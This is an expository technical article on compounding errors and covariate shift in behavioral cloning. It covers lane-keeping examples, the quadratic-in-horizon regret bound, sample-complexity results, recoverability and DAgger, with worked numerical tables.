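# Compounding errors and covariate shift in behavioral cloning

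## How a cloned policy drifts away from its training data

Behavioral cloning trains a machine to do a task by copying an expert, which can be a person or a program. The expert performs the task many times while a computer records each situation and the action the expert took in it. A learning algorithm then fits a function from situations to actions, much as it would fit a function from photographs to labels. It learns only from the recordings and can't consult the expert again or practise the task. Robotics and autonomous driving use the method widely, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also count text generation by language models as an application.

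When a cloned policy runs, its small errors lead it into situations the expert never encountered. It has no examples to copy there, so it may err again. Researchers have studied since the late 1980s how much harm this does and under what conditions.

### A car that keeps to its lane

Suppose engineers want a car to stay in its lane on a country road. A person drives it for some hours while a recorder stores the camera image and the steering angle ten times a second. The car's *state* at each moment is its distance from the lane centre, its heading and its speed. The camera image is only an *observation*, a partial view of the state, though much of the theory ignores the difference. The steering angle is the *action*. A *policy* is any rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The driver has a policy, though nobody could write it down, and the network that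 the engineers fit to the recordings is another.

The *dynamics* determine which state follows from a given state and action, and in driving they depend on the road and the mechanics of the car. An episode lasts for a set number of decisions, the *horizon* H, so a one-minute drive at ten decisions a second has H = 600. Each step can carry a *reward*, such as 1 if the car is in its lane and 0 if it is not. Behavioral cloning never uses the reward in training, but analysts can use it to score the resulting policy. A *rollout* is an episode in which the network steers, so each new state depends on the network's own last action.

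Training looks for the policy π that minimises

average over s drawn from d\* of loss(π(s), π\*(s)),

where π\* is the expert's policy, d\* is the distribution of states the expert visits, and the loss is some measure of disagreement between two steering angles. What the engineers actually want, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) set out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is the same expression with d\* replaced by d_π, the distribution of states that π itself visits. The change of one symbol makes the problem a good deal harder. Nobody can compute d_π when the dynamics are unknown; the only way to sample from it is to run the policy. And d_π moves whenever π does, so the thing being minimised shifts under the minimiser.

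This drift does not arise in ordinary supervised learning, whose guarantees assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, error on held-out data is a fair forecast of error in use. A classifier that mislabels a photograph does not affect which photograph comes next, but a steering network that turns slightly too far left changes the next image because the car is now further left. As Bagnell (2015) writes in *An Invitation to Imitation*, "learning errors cascade in imitation learning but are independent in supervised learning."

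Bagnell's example is a car in a video game, steered by a policy that maps screenshots to steering angles. The policy drives off the road because one error leads to others. After the first error, the car leaves the middle of the road, the next screenshot looks unlike most of the training set, and another error becomes more likely. The training set has almost no examples from near the edge of the road. Bagnell rules out other explanations. A linear predictor is rich enough for the task, the error on held-out screenshots is close to the training error, so the policy is not overfitting, and a very large training set does not fix the problem. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows the same effect in a modern system. It compares two policies that start near the road boundary, a kind of state that expert driving logs rarely contain, and the cloned policy steers too little and drifts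 off the road.

A policy's actions can affect its later inputs in ways other than changing the car's position on the road. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car whose policy also receives its own previous action as input. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so repeating the last action predicts the data very well. If a policy that has learned this rule brakes once by mistake, it receives that action as its next input and keeps braking.

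### Measuring the gap

*On-expert error* is the policy's prediction error on states from the expert's trajectories, and it can be estimated from held-out recordings. *Rollout error* is how far the policy goes wrong on the states it reaches by itself. Measuring it requires a rollout or a simulator, however much recorded data there is. *Regret* is the expert's expected total reward minus the policy's. A cloned car can steer differently from the driver at every step and still have no regret, provided it stays in its lane.

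The policy with the lowest on-expert error can have the highest rollout error. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at the driver-assistance company comma.ai trained one policy on recorded driving and two others by practice in simulators built from such recordings. On held-out recordings, the first policy had the lowest trajectory error, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. The team then started each policy at small offsets in a separate simulator and checked whether the car settled into a sensible lane position. The first policy passed 5 of 24 tests, and the other two each passed all 24. The tests single out recovery from an offset, where one would expect cloning to be weakest, so they probably exaggerate the gap on an uneventful drive.

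### Covariate shift and compounding error

*Covariate shift* is a term from general statistics. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, give the textbook form:

p_train(Y | X) = p_test(Y | X), but p_train(X) ≠ p_test(X).

Under covariate shift, the rule linking inputs to outputs stays the same but the mix of inputs changes. For the car, the input is its state and the output is the right steering angle. The right response to being half a metre left of centre is the same in the recording and the rollout, but that state is rare in the recording and more common in the rollout. Seo and colleagues study a shift that exists before the policy has driven, as when a faulty camera over-represents some stretches of road. Most of the cloning literature studies the shift the policy causes by acting, which is the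 difference between the states in the training data and the states it meets in a rollout. Spencer and colleagues measure this shift by dividing how often the learner visits a state by how often the expert does. The ratio is infinite if the learner reaches a state the expert never visits.

*Compounding error* is the growth in rollout error beyond what a policy would accumulate if each mistake had no effect on later ones. For example, a policy that picks a wrong action on 1 percent of expert states would make about six wrong actions over 600 decisions if its mistakes didn't affect one another. A crash alone does not show that errors compounded, because a policy with a large error on expert states can crash even without compounding.

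Writers often treat the terms as synonyms; *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, uses "covariate shift or compounding error" to name a single issue. Covariate shift is necessary for compounding but not sufficient. If the rollout states had the same distribution as the expert's, the policy would still err at a 1 percent rate and the count would stay at six.

A toy version of the car makes this concrete. Let x be the distance from the lane centre in centimetres, and suppose the recorded driver always sat exactly at x = 0. The cloned policy makes the same steering error at every step, worth one centimetre to the left. How it responds to an offset that is already there is a separate matter, and the recordings hold no information about it because they contain no offsets. Write a for the fraction of an offset that survives to the next step:

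x_next = a·x + 1.

The car is in its lane while x is at most one metre, the limit that Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) used in the simulator for *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. If a = 0.9, the policy happens to steer a tenth of the way back at each step, and the car settles about 10 centimetres off centre. Almost every state it visits is missing from the training data and the learner-to-expert ratio is infinite, but the regret is zero. If a = 1, the policy does not respond to offsets, so each error lasts for the rest of the drive and the car is out of its lane after ten seconds. If a = 1.1, the policy steers further out when the car is off centre, and the car leaves its lane at the 26th step.

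All three policies have exactly the same on-expert error. No test on held-out recordings could tell them apart.

The harmless case also occurs outside toy examples. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) simulated a system in which disturbances die out by themselves and fed it random control inputs. The system left the expert's path at once, but the deviations did not accumulate. Ross and colleagues make the related point that one mistake does limited harm if the expert could take over afterward and return to its usual states within a few steps.

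### Where the worry came from

The first well-known case was also a road vehicle, a modified Chevy van steered by ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the road centre seven metres ahead. This version did not clone a driver, although later accounts tend to say it did. But he was already considering training on live images while a person drove, and he warned that the network would need examples of getting back to the centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

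The next version did learn from a person, in under five minutes of driving. Pomerleau explained in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the network never receives an example of misalignment, even though it will sometimes stray when it drives. He added shifted and rotated copies of the camera images to the training data to address this.

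Two decades later, Ross and Bagnell (2010) formalized the problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proving a regret bound that grows with the square of the horizon. Engineers still ran into the problem in practice. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a much larger network to imitate human steering and reported that data from the human driver alone was not sufficient, because without examples of recovery "the car will slowly drift off the road." The tutorial *Foundations of Behavior Cloning* (2026) covers compounding errors in large language models as well as in robotics.

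### What kinds of evidence there are

A worst-case proof gives an upper bound on the regret that a given on-expert error can lead to in any environment the assumptions allow. If someone also constructs an environment where the regret reaches that bound, nobody can lower the bound without adding an assumption. Such an environment can be tiny and artificial, though, and the proof doesn't show whether any real road resembles it.

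Other proofs establish how many recorded drives are enough to guarantee regret below a chosen level. These proofs have to derive the on-expert error, and the answer can depend on the loss function used in training. Foster and colleagues distinguish a limit on one algorithm from an information-theoretic limit, which applies to every algorithm that learns from the same recordings. Showing that one form of cloning needs many drives does not settle whether another form would need fewer. These proofs also rely on assumptions about the learner, commonly *realizability*, meaning that the set of policies being searched contains the expert's own. Foster and colleagues concede that the assumptions in theoretical work are "often too coarse" to explain the instabilities that practitioners report.

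Robots often do better when they carry out a long run of predicted actions before looking again. A popular explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tests this by adding expert corrections at states the policy itself reached. If the explanation is right, the advantage of long runs should shrink once the training data covers those states. An experiment like this can establish a cause only for the tasks it includes, and its interventions seldom change only one thing. Corrections, for example, add data as well as changing which states the data covers. The choice of task also matters. Spencer and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks of their day were so simple that plain cloning solved them, which makes them useless for finding out when errors compound.

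*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measures the drift directly. It starts a simulated robot from a given state, runs it with and without a small error added to one action, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the two runs over the following steps. A positive slope means the error is growing, and a negative slope means it is shrinking. The paper does this both with the remaining actions replayed blindly and with the policy choosing a new action at every step. This is close to measuring *a* in the toy car, state by state. At many states, though, the slope is too small or too noisy to classify, and the result depends on how many steps the fit includes.

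Some measurements capture the shift but not its effect on performance. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compares language models that fix software bugs with the stronger model they were trained to copy. It converts the history of each attempt, turn by turn, into a list of numbers and computes a statistical distance between student and expert. A large distance shows that the student has drifted from the expert's path, but the student could still have fixed the bug by another route.

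## Worst-case proofs that error grows with the square of the horizon

The best-known theorem about behavioral cloning assumes that a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and assumes nothing about what it does in other states. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that over H decisions such a policy does at most H²ε worse than the expert. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples this bound, even if ε stays the same.

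### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses costs where the driving example used rewards. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so a car might pay 1 for a step outside its lane and 0 for a step inside it. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over an episode, and the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. In the form that Ross and colleagues give, the theorem reads:

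if π disagrees with π\* with average probability ε over states drawn from d\*, then J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + H²ε.

The proof uses two identical cars on identical roads, one driven by the expert and the other by the learned policy, with the same gusts of wind hitting both. The cars stay in the same state as long as the policy chooses the expert's actions. The policy's first mistake therefore happens in a state that the expert visits, and ε measures how often the policy makes mistakes in those states.

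Let ε_t be the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert in the expert's t-th state. The average of ε_1, …, ε_H is ε, so their sum is Hε. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the chance that the policy has erred by step t is at most ε_1 + … + ε_t, which is at most Hε.

Until its first mistake, the policy incurs the same cost as the expert. From then on, in the worst case, the policy incurs a cost of 1 at every step while the expert incurs 0. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most the probability that the policy has erred by step t, which is at most Hε. Summing over H steps bounds the total expected extra cost by H²ε.

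The cost per step is at most 1, so the extra cost over H steps is at most H. The theorem's bound of H²ε therefore improves on this limit only when ε is below 1/H. For a car that errs on 1 percent of expert states over 600 decisions, H²ε is 3,600, but the total cost of the drive can't exceed 600.

Janson's (2024) lecture slides, *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, derive the same bound by considering mistakes one at a time. On the expert's path, the policy makes Hε mistakes on average. Replacing one wrong action with the expert's action, and letting the learned policy continue afterward, changes the total by at most H. The bound therefore has one factor of H for the number of steps at which the policy can err and another for the largest possible effect of each error. That effect depends on the environment, which is why later theory emphasizes recoverability, the most harm one wrong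 action can do if the expert takes over afterward.

### What the numbers look like

Suppose H = 100 and ε = 0.001, so the policy errs on one expert state in a thousand. If each mistake cost one unit and had no further effect, the expected cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

Now suppose instead that the policy is lost for good after its first mistake and pays 1 at every step from there on. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this case to explain the theorem informally. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and costs H − t + 1, so the expected total is

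Hε + (H−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)^(H−1).

With these numbers the sum is 4.89, about 49 times the total for isolated mistakes. The policy completes all 100 steps without a mistake in about 90 percent of episodes, which add nothing to the sum. In the rest, it loses slightly more than half of the steps on average.

The same arithmetic for longer tasks, with ε still at 0.001, gives:

| Horizon H | Isolated mistakes | Lost after the first mistake | Smaller of H and H²ε |
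|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 steps to 200 doubles the total error if the policy recovers after each mistake, and nearly quadruples it if the policy never recovers. By 1,000 steps, growth in the second case has slowed, because most episodes contain a mistake and an episode's total error can't exceed its length. The growth is therefore roughly quadratic only while Hε is well below 1.

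At 100 steps, the theorem's bound of 10 is about double the lost policy's 4.89. The bound is larger because it must also hold for policies whose errors all fall at the start of the episode, where they do the most harm, while the 4.89 comes from errors spread evenly over the episode.

### An environment that reaches the bound

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which a policy does about as badly as the theorem permits. Janson writes out a version with three states, which we can call the start, the road and the ditch. Each step on the road earns a reward of 1, and the other two states earn nothing. The expert moves from the start to the road and stays there, so it collects a total reward of H − 1.

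The learned policy behaves as follows:

- At the start it goes to the ditch with probability Hε, and otherwise to the road.
- On the road it does what the expert does.
- In the ditch it keeps choosing an action that leaves it in the ditch. The expert would choose differently there, but the expert is never in the ditch.

On the expert's path of H states, the policy disagrees with the expert only at the first state, with probability Hε, so its average error rate over the path is exactly ε. Its disagreement in the ditch doesn't count toward this rate because the recordings contain no ditch. But the policy loses all H − 1 units of reward whenever it goes wrong at the start, so its regret is Hε(H − 1). For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, it goes wrong in one episode in ten and loses 99 each time, for an average loss of 9.9 against a bound of 10. In Ross and Bagnell's version, as Ross and colleagues report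 it, the policy's cost is (1 − εH)J(π\*) + H²ε, which equals the bound only when the expert's cost is zero.

The bound is *tight*, meaning that at least one environment reaches it, but regret can be much smaller in other environments. The theorem's 0-1 loss also counts any difference between two actions as a complete mistake, so the toy car that settles 10 centimetres off centre has ε = 1. The bound then allows the largest possible regret, even though the car never leaves its lane.

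Ross and colleagues trace the quadratic effect further back, to a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in sequence prediction. A predictor learns to guess the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate ε, and then has to work from its own previous guess. The expected number of mistakes over H items is

H/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

The formula fits a sequence with two possible values, in which one mistake makes every later guess wrong until a second mistake flips them back. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001 it gives about 4.7 mistakes, close to the 4.89 of the lost policy. The two counts diverge over very long sequences, because a predictor choosing between two values is still right half the time by chance.

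### Discounted rewards

Many analyses of sequential decisions replace the fixed horizon with a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which acts as an effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, prove the corresponding bound. They measure the disagreement between policy and expert by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let δ be this distance between the two action distributions, averaged over the states the expert visits, and let R_max be the largest possible size of a reward. The difference between the expert's value and the policy's is then at most

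2·R_max·δ / (1−γ)².

The proof first shows that a distance of δ between the actions can separate the distributions of visited states by at most δγ/(1−γ), because each different action can lead to a different next state and these differences accumulate. Adding the difference in the actions themselves raises the bound to δ/(1−γ). Finally, total value is average reward multiplied by the effective horizon, which brings in the second 1/(1−γ) along with the 2·R_max. In this version, one factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the drift in states and the other from the number of steps over which reward adds up.

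With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.001 and R_max = 1, the bound is 20. It includes a factor of 2 because Xu and colleagues allow rewards from −R_max to R_max. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same derivation gives 10, which equals H²ε for H = 100 and ε = 0.001.

In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, the amount of recorded data that cloning needs for a given regret also grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the data needed by sixteen. This is because they combine a quadratic penalty with a general statistical guarantee under which error falls only as one over the square root of the sample size. The proofs by Rajaraman and colleagues described below avoid that slow guarantee, so the number of recordings needed grows only with the square of the horizon.

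### An expert who does not always do the same thing

A human driver will pass a parked van on slightly different lines on different days. A policy that outputs a single action in each state can't match that variation, so its measured error rate includes the driver's own randomness. Also in 2010, Syed and Schapire proved in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* that if such a policy disagrees with the recorded action with probability at most ε at every time step, its regret is at most 2√ε·H²·R_max.

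The square root makes this bound much weaker than the one for a deterministic expert. The square root comes from dividing the states into two groups by a threshold ε₁. The first group contains every state in which the expert departs from the policy's action with probability above ε₁. These states make up at most ε/ε₁ of the expert's visits, because otherwise the total error would exceed ε. By the argument about first mistakes, they lower the policy's return by at most (ε/ε₁)H² in units of R_max. In the remaining states the expert departs from the policy's action with probability at most ε₁ per step, which lowers the return by at most another ε₁H². The sum is smallest at ε₁ = √ε, where it equals 2√ε·H².

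Syed and Schapire prove a bound of εH²·R_max, without the square root, even for a random expert, when the policy's action distribution is identical to the expert's in all but a fraction ε of states. The square root therefore comes from copying a random expert with a policy that always picks one action.

They also observe that the square root is often unnecessary. If an optimal expert chooses between two equally good actions by tossing a coin, a policy that always takes the first disagrees with the expert half the time but loses no reward. For near-optimal experts, they prove a second bound of 4εH³·R_max plus the expert's shortfall in reward relative to the best possible policy. Halving ε halves the first term of this bound, whereas the bound with the square root halves only when ε falls to a quarter of its value. However, the second bound has an extra factor of H.

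Neither bound is useful at an error rate of one in a thousand. For an optimal expert and H = 100, both are below the largest possible regret only when ε is less than 1/(4H²), or one in 40,000.

### From error rates to numbers of recordings

All these theorems take the error rate ε as given, but in practice it depends on the recordings and on the set of policies that the learning algorithm searches. Spencer and colleagues separate two cases. If the set contains the expert's policy, enough data drives ε to zero, and the H² term goes to zero with it. If it doesn't, some error remains however much data there is. In this second case, they conclude that if the expert also leaves some states unvisited, quadratic growth in the worst case is unavoidable without further access to the expert.

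Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's ditch example, cloning has zero regret after a single recording. That episode contains the right action for every state the expert visits, and a policy that copies those actions never leaves those states. The example proves that a policy with error rate ε could lose H²ε, but it doesn't establish how much data cloning needs or whether learning from recordings would ever produce such a policy.

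Rajaraman and colleagues therefore bound regret by the number of recorded episodes, N. They assume a finite number S of states and, at first, a deterministic expert. The expert's action in a given state may change from one time step to another, so the learner treats each step separately. A cloned policy copies the expert exactly wherever the recordings contain the current state at the current step, and must guess elsewhere.

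Its error rate is then at most the chance that the expert's next episode passes through a state missing from the data. A state that the expert occupies with probability p at some step is absent from all N recordings with probability (1−p)^N, so it contributes p(1−p)^N to that chance. Common states contribute little because they are almost certainly in the data, and very rare ones because the expert hardly ever meets them. The contribution is largest at p = 1/(N+1), where it is at most 4/(9N), so the error rate over S states is at most 4S/(9N). Substituting this for ε in Ross and Bagnell's theorem gives a regret of at most order SH²/N.

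For 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, the bound is about 22 out of a possible 100. Reducing it to 1 would take about 222,000 recordings, and doubling the length of the task would quadruple that number. The bound is proportional to the number of states, and a camera image can take so many values that the bound is too large to be useful for a real car. Rajaraman and colleagues leave the extension beyond finite state spaces as an open question.

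They also prove that no other way of learning from the recordings can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Their environment has one common state, many rare states and a bad state that gives no reward. At each step, taking the expert's action returns the learner to a fresh random draw from the common and rare states, and any other action sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. Each rare state comes up with probability 1/(N+1), the value at which missing data does the most harm. With 50 rare states, 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, the learner reaches a state for which it has no recorded action at that step in about one episode in six. A wrong guess there loses all the remaining reward.

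The right action in a state can change from step to step, so a recording of that state at step 10 doesn't show which action is right at step 11. This dependence on the time step accounts for one of the two factors of H. Foster and colleagues later revised this account by analysing cloning with log loss for policies that share parameters across time steps.

The bound also holds for a stochastic expert, with an extra factor of log N. The learner plays each action as often as the expert did in the recordings of that state and step, and picks uniformly in states with no data. The error in estimating the expert's exact action probabilities would shrink only like the square root of A/N, where A is the number of actions. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid relying on this estimate by showing that the learner does as well on average as a policy that repeats the action from the first recording to visit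 the current state. They then compare this policy with an imaginary one that follows the same rule but uses the real expert in unrecorded states. The imaginary policy has the same expected reward as the expert, and it can differ from the first policy only after an episode reaches an unrecorded state. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the number of actions.

### Asking the expert for more help

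DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets the learner act for itself, has the expert name the right action in each state it reaches, and retrains the policy on all the states collected so far. Rajaraman and colleagues show that N episodes of this interaction give no better worst-case guarantee than N recorded expert demonstrations, although one would expect the interaction to help.

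Their environment with the inescapable bad state shows why. A learner that departs from the expert's advice falls into the bad state, where the expert's answers are no help in learning about any other state. It therefore learns the most by following the advice at every step, which gives it only an ordinary recording of the expert.

This is consistent with the much better guarantee that Ross and colleagues prove for DAgger, in which total cost grows as uHε. Here ε is the error on states the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. In Rajaraman's environment even the expert can't get out of the bad state, so u is as large as H and the bound is again quadratic in H. Ross and colleagues had already noted that forward training, an earlier method that trains a separate policy for each time step, does not improve on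 cloning when u is of order H.

### Knowing how the environment works

Knowing the dynamics does help. Suppose the learner has the same N recordings of a deterministic expert and also knows the probability of each next state given the current state and action, but not the reward. It can then calculate how often any policy would visit any state, including states missing from the recordings, so it can plan a way back after a mistake.

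Rajaraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called MIMIC-MD. It splits the recordings at random into two halves and copies the expert exactly in every state that appears in the first half. Some episodes in the second half leave those states and show where the expert tends to go from there. In states missing from the first half, the algorithm chooses actions so that its own state visits, calculated from the known dynamics, match those episodes as closely as possible.

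With S states, H steps and N recordings, the regret is at most on the order of SH^(3/2)/N or H√(S/N), whichever is smaller. The first bound is smaller than the one for cloning by a factor of √H. The second grows only linearly with the horizon but shrinks more slowly as N increases. For 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, ignoring constant factors, the two bounds are 5 and about 7, compared with 50 for cloning.

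The matching step is hard to compute. It involves polynomials whose degree equals the horizon, and in general no fast method solves such problems exactly. Rajaraman and colleagues show that an approximate solution and approximate knowledge of the dynamics are enough, provided the errors are small. Kakade and Sun's lecture slides, *Imitation Learning*, give a similar result for discounted rewards. If the dynamics are known, choosing the policy whose states and actions best match the expert's gives a regret that grows linearly with the effective horizon, whereas their bound for cloning is quadratic. Their method is also computationally inefficient, because it needs the state distribution of every candidate policy.

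Even a learner that knows the dynamics perfectly has regret of order SH/N in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with an environment in which each episode stays in its starting state and only the expert's action earns a reward. With probability of order S/N, the learner starts in a state missing from the N demonstrations and has to guess for all H steps. It visits exactly the states the expert would have visited, so none of this regret comes from covariate shift.

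## How the environment decides the cost of a mistake

The H²ε theorem covers the case where the first mistake ruins the rest of the episode, but many mistakes do far less harm. A competent driver who takes the wheel can return a car from a paved shoulder to its lane within a second or two, but can't help a car that has gone over a cliff. *Recoverability*, written μ, measures how much harm a mistake does if an expert takes over right after it. When μ is small, regret can grow linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically, provided the policy also makes few mistakes in the states it reaches by itself.

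### The price of one wrong action

Suppose the car is in state s at step t. Let Q_t(s, a) be the total reward it can expect from that step to the end if it takes action a now and the expert drives from then on. Foster and colleagues define

μ = the largest value of Q_t(s, π\*(s)) − Q_t(s, a) over all steps t, states s and actions a,

counting any negative difference as zero. The two terms describe episodes that start from the same state and differ in a single action. The expert drives the remainder of both, so the difference is the price of that one action. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, μ lies between 0 and H. Ross and colleagues had used the same quantity in 2011 under the name u, with costs in place of rewards, and took the maximum only over states that the learned policy can reach.

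If a wrong action puts the car on the shoulder at a cost of one unit, and the expert can return to the lane at the next step, μ is 1. If the car gets stuck in mud for five steps, μ is 5. If a mistake at the start can send the car over a cliff, μ is H.

Ross and colleagues also note that μ stays bounded, however long the task is, if the effect of an earlier wrong action on the car's state shrinks by a constant factor at each step while the expert is driving. When 90 percent of the effect survives each step, μ is of the order of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 steps' worth of reward. Incremental stability plays a similar role in the theory of continuous control.

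### From regret to a sum of mistakes

Regret compares two whole episodes, while μ compares episodes that differ in one action. Ross and colleagues connect the two through a chain of hybrid drivers. Let π_k be the hybrid in which the learned policy drives the first k steps and the expert drives the rest. Then π_0 is the expert and π_H is the learned policy. Writing J for expected total reward, the regret splits into H differences between neighbours:

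J(π\*) − J(π) = [J(π_0) − J(π_1)] + [J(π_1) − J(π_2)] + … + [J(π_{H−1}) − J(π_H)].

Consider the bracket J(π_{t−1}) − J(π_t). In both hybrids the learned policy drives up to step t − 1, so the car arrives at step t with the same distribution of states, d_π^t. The expert chooses the action at step t in one hybrid and the learned policy chooses it in the other. From step t + 1 the expert drives in both. The bracket is therefore the average price of the learned policy's action at step t, and adding up all the brackets gives the *performance-difference identity*:

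J(π\*) − J(π) = sum over t of the average, for s drawn from d_π^t, of Q_t(s, π\*(s)) − Q_t(s, π(s)).

This is an exact equation for any environment. Where the policy agrees with the expert, the term is zero. Where it disagrees, the term is at most μ. If ε_π is the policy's rate of disagreement with the expert, averaged over the states the policy itself visits, then

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ μHε_π.

The sum runs over the learner's states because the learned policy drives first in every hybrid. The order can also be reversed, with the expert driving first and the learned policy finishing. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) write out both versions in *Of Moments and Matching*. In the reversed version, the sum runs over the expert's states, where recordings are available. But the harm from each mistake then depends on how the learned policy drives afterward, and it can reach H even on a road where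 the expert could easily recover, which leads back to H²ε. Neither version combines the expert's states with the expert's recovery, so a small μ does not help cloning unless something also limits the learned policy's errors away from the expert's path.

### How DAgger limits errors on the learner's own states

DAgger can find a policy with a small ε_π by retraining the policy each round on all the states the expert has labelled so far. Let ε_N be the average loss of the single policy that best fits the pooled states from N rounds, where the loss is never below the 0-1 error.

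Each policy drives before it has seen the labels for that round's states, so its loss there can exceed ε_N. For a suitable convex loss, refitting to all past data makes the average excess shrink toward zero as rounds accumulate. (Learning theorists call this a no-regret property, which is a different sense of regret.) The average of the N policies' losses on their own states is therefore at most ε_N plus a small excess. At least one of the policies does no worse than the average, and putting that policy into the inequality above gives

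J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ μHε_N + a constant

after a number of rounds of order μH, ignoring logarithmic factors. This assumes unlimited driving in each round. With a fixed number of drives per round, Ross and colleagues' guarantee needs on the order of μ²H² rounds.

The ε_N in this bound is the error of a single policy that has to match the expert both in ordinary states and in the unusual states that early, poor policies reached. With a small policy class, it can be larger than the ε in the H²ε theorem, which is the error on states the expert visits.

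Ross and colleagues saw the benefit of training on such odd states in a simulator of Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumps over an obstacle from some distance away. The cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle, and more recordings of the planner did not help. With DAgger, the controller reached these positions in training and learned to get free. The planner could presumably have jumped from the stuck position, so the position was recoverable in the sense of μ, even though the cloned controller never recovered from it.

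### A road with shoulders and a cliff edge

The table gives upper bounds on regret for three roads, again with H = 100 and an error rate of 0.001. In one column, the error rate holds on the states the policy visits, as in the DAgger analysis, and in the other it holds only on the states the expert visits, as in behavioral cloning.

| Road | μ | Error 0.001 on the policy's own states | Error 0.001 on the expert's states only |
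|---|---|---|---|
| Paved shoulder, back at the next step | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Muddy verge, five steps lost | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Cliff edge | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Keeping error low on the states the policy itself visits reduces the worst-case loss by a factor of 100 on the paved road but makes no difference at the cliff edge. Spencer and colleagues construct environments of all three kinds. When the expert needs k steps to return to the road, DAgger's loss is of order kHε, while cloning's loss can be of order H²ε even when k is 1.

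The paved road shows how cloning can do so badly. Suppose the policy errs on the road at a constant rate of 0.001 per step and, because it has never seen the shoulder, always picks the wrong action there. Although one correct action would bring it back, its expected loss is 4.9, the same as that of the lost policy in the earlier arithmetic. The identity gives exactly this loss, since the policy disagrees with the expert on about 4.9 percent of its own states and 100 × 0.049 × 1 = 4.9.

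The rules of a task can make an otherwise unrecoverable mistake recoverable. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on a kart-racing track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. The game puts a fallen kart back in the centre of the track, so a fall does little harm. Training on more laps driven by a human did not reduce the cloned kart's falls, but after 15 rounds of DAgger the kart no longer fell.

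μ also affects how much an expert's labels are worth. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round, and prove a regret of order μH·log(B)/N for N labels and a class of B policies that includes a deterministic expert. They compare this with Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning with log loss. If a label costs C times as much as one recorded state and action, labels give the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ, where R is the largest possible total reward. With R = 100, labels are worth buying on the paved road at a price well below 100, and on the muddy one at a price well below 20. At the cliff edge the threshold is 1, and Li and Zhang assume that a label never costs less than that.

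### Easy, Goldilocks and hard problems

Spencer and colleagues study when behavioral cloning can succeed without consulting an expert during training. They assume unlimited recordings, so the answer depends on whether the policy class contains the expert's policy and how much more often the learner visits a state than the expert does.

The realizable case is called the *easy* regime because enough data removes the regret, even at a cliff edge. Getting close to zero regret can still take many recordings. In the worst-case environment of Rajaraman and colleagues, which is realizable, regret is of order SH²/N.

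In the *hard* regime, no policy in the class matches the expert, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits, so the ratio of learner to expert visits at those states is infinite. In this regime, cloning can't avoid the H²ε loss in the worst case.

The *Goldilocks* regime lies between them. The class does not contain the expert, but the expert visits every state the learner visits, at least occasionally, so the ratio never exceeds some number C. A human driver might spend 1 percent of the time on the shoulder and the cloned car 5 percent, which is a ratio of 5. Because the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its error rate on its own states is at most Cε. Substituting this into the inequality from the performance-difference identity gives a regret of at most

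the smaller of HCμε and H²ε.

For H = 100, ε = 0.001, μ = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 0.5, compared with 10 without the limit on the ratio. The bound is no longer an improvement once Cμ reaches H, so no value of C helps at a cliff edge, where μ = H.

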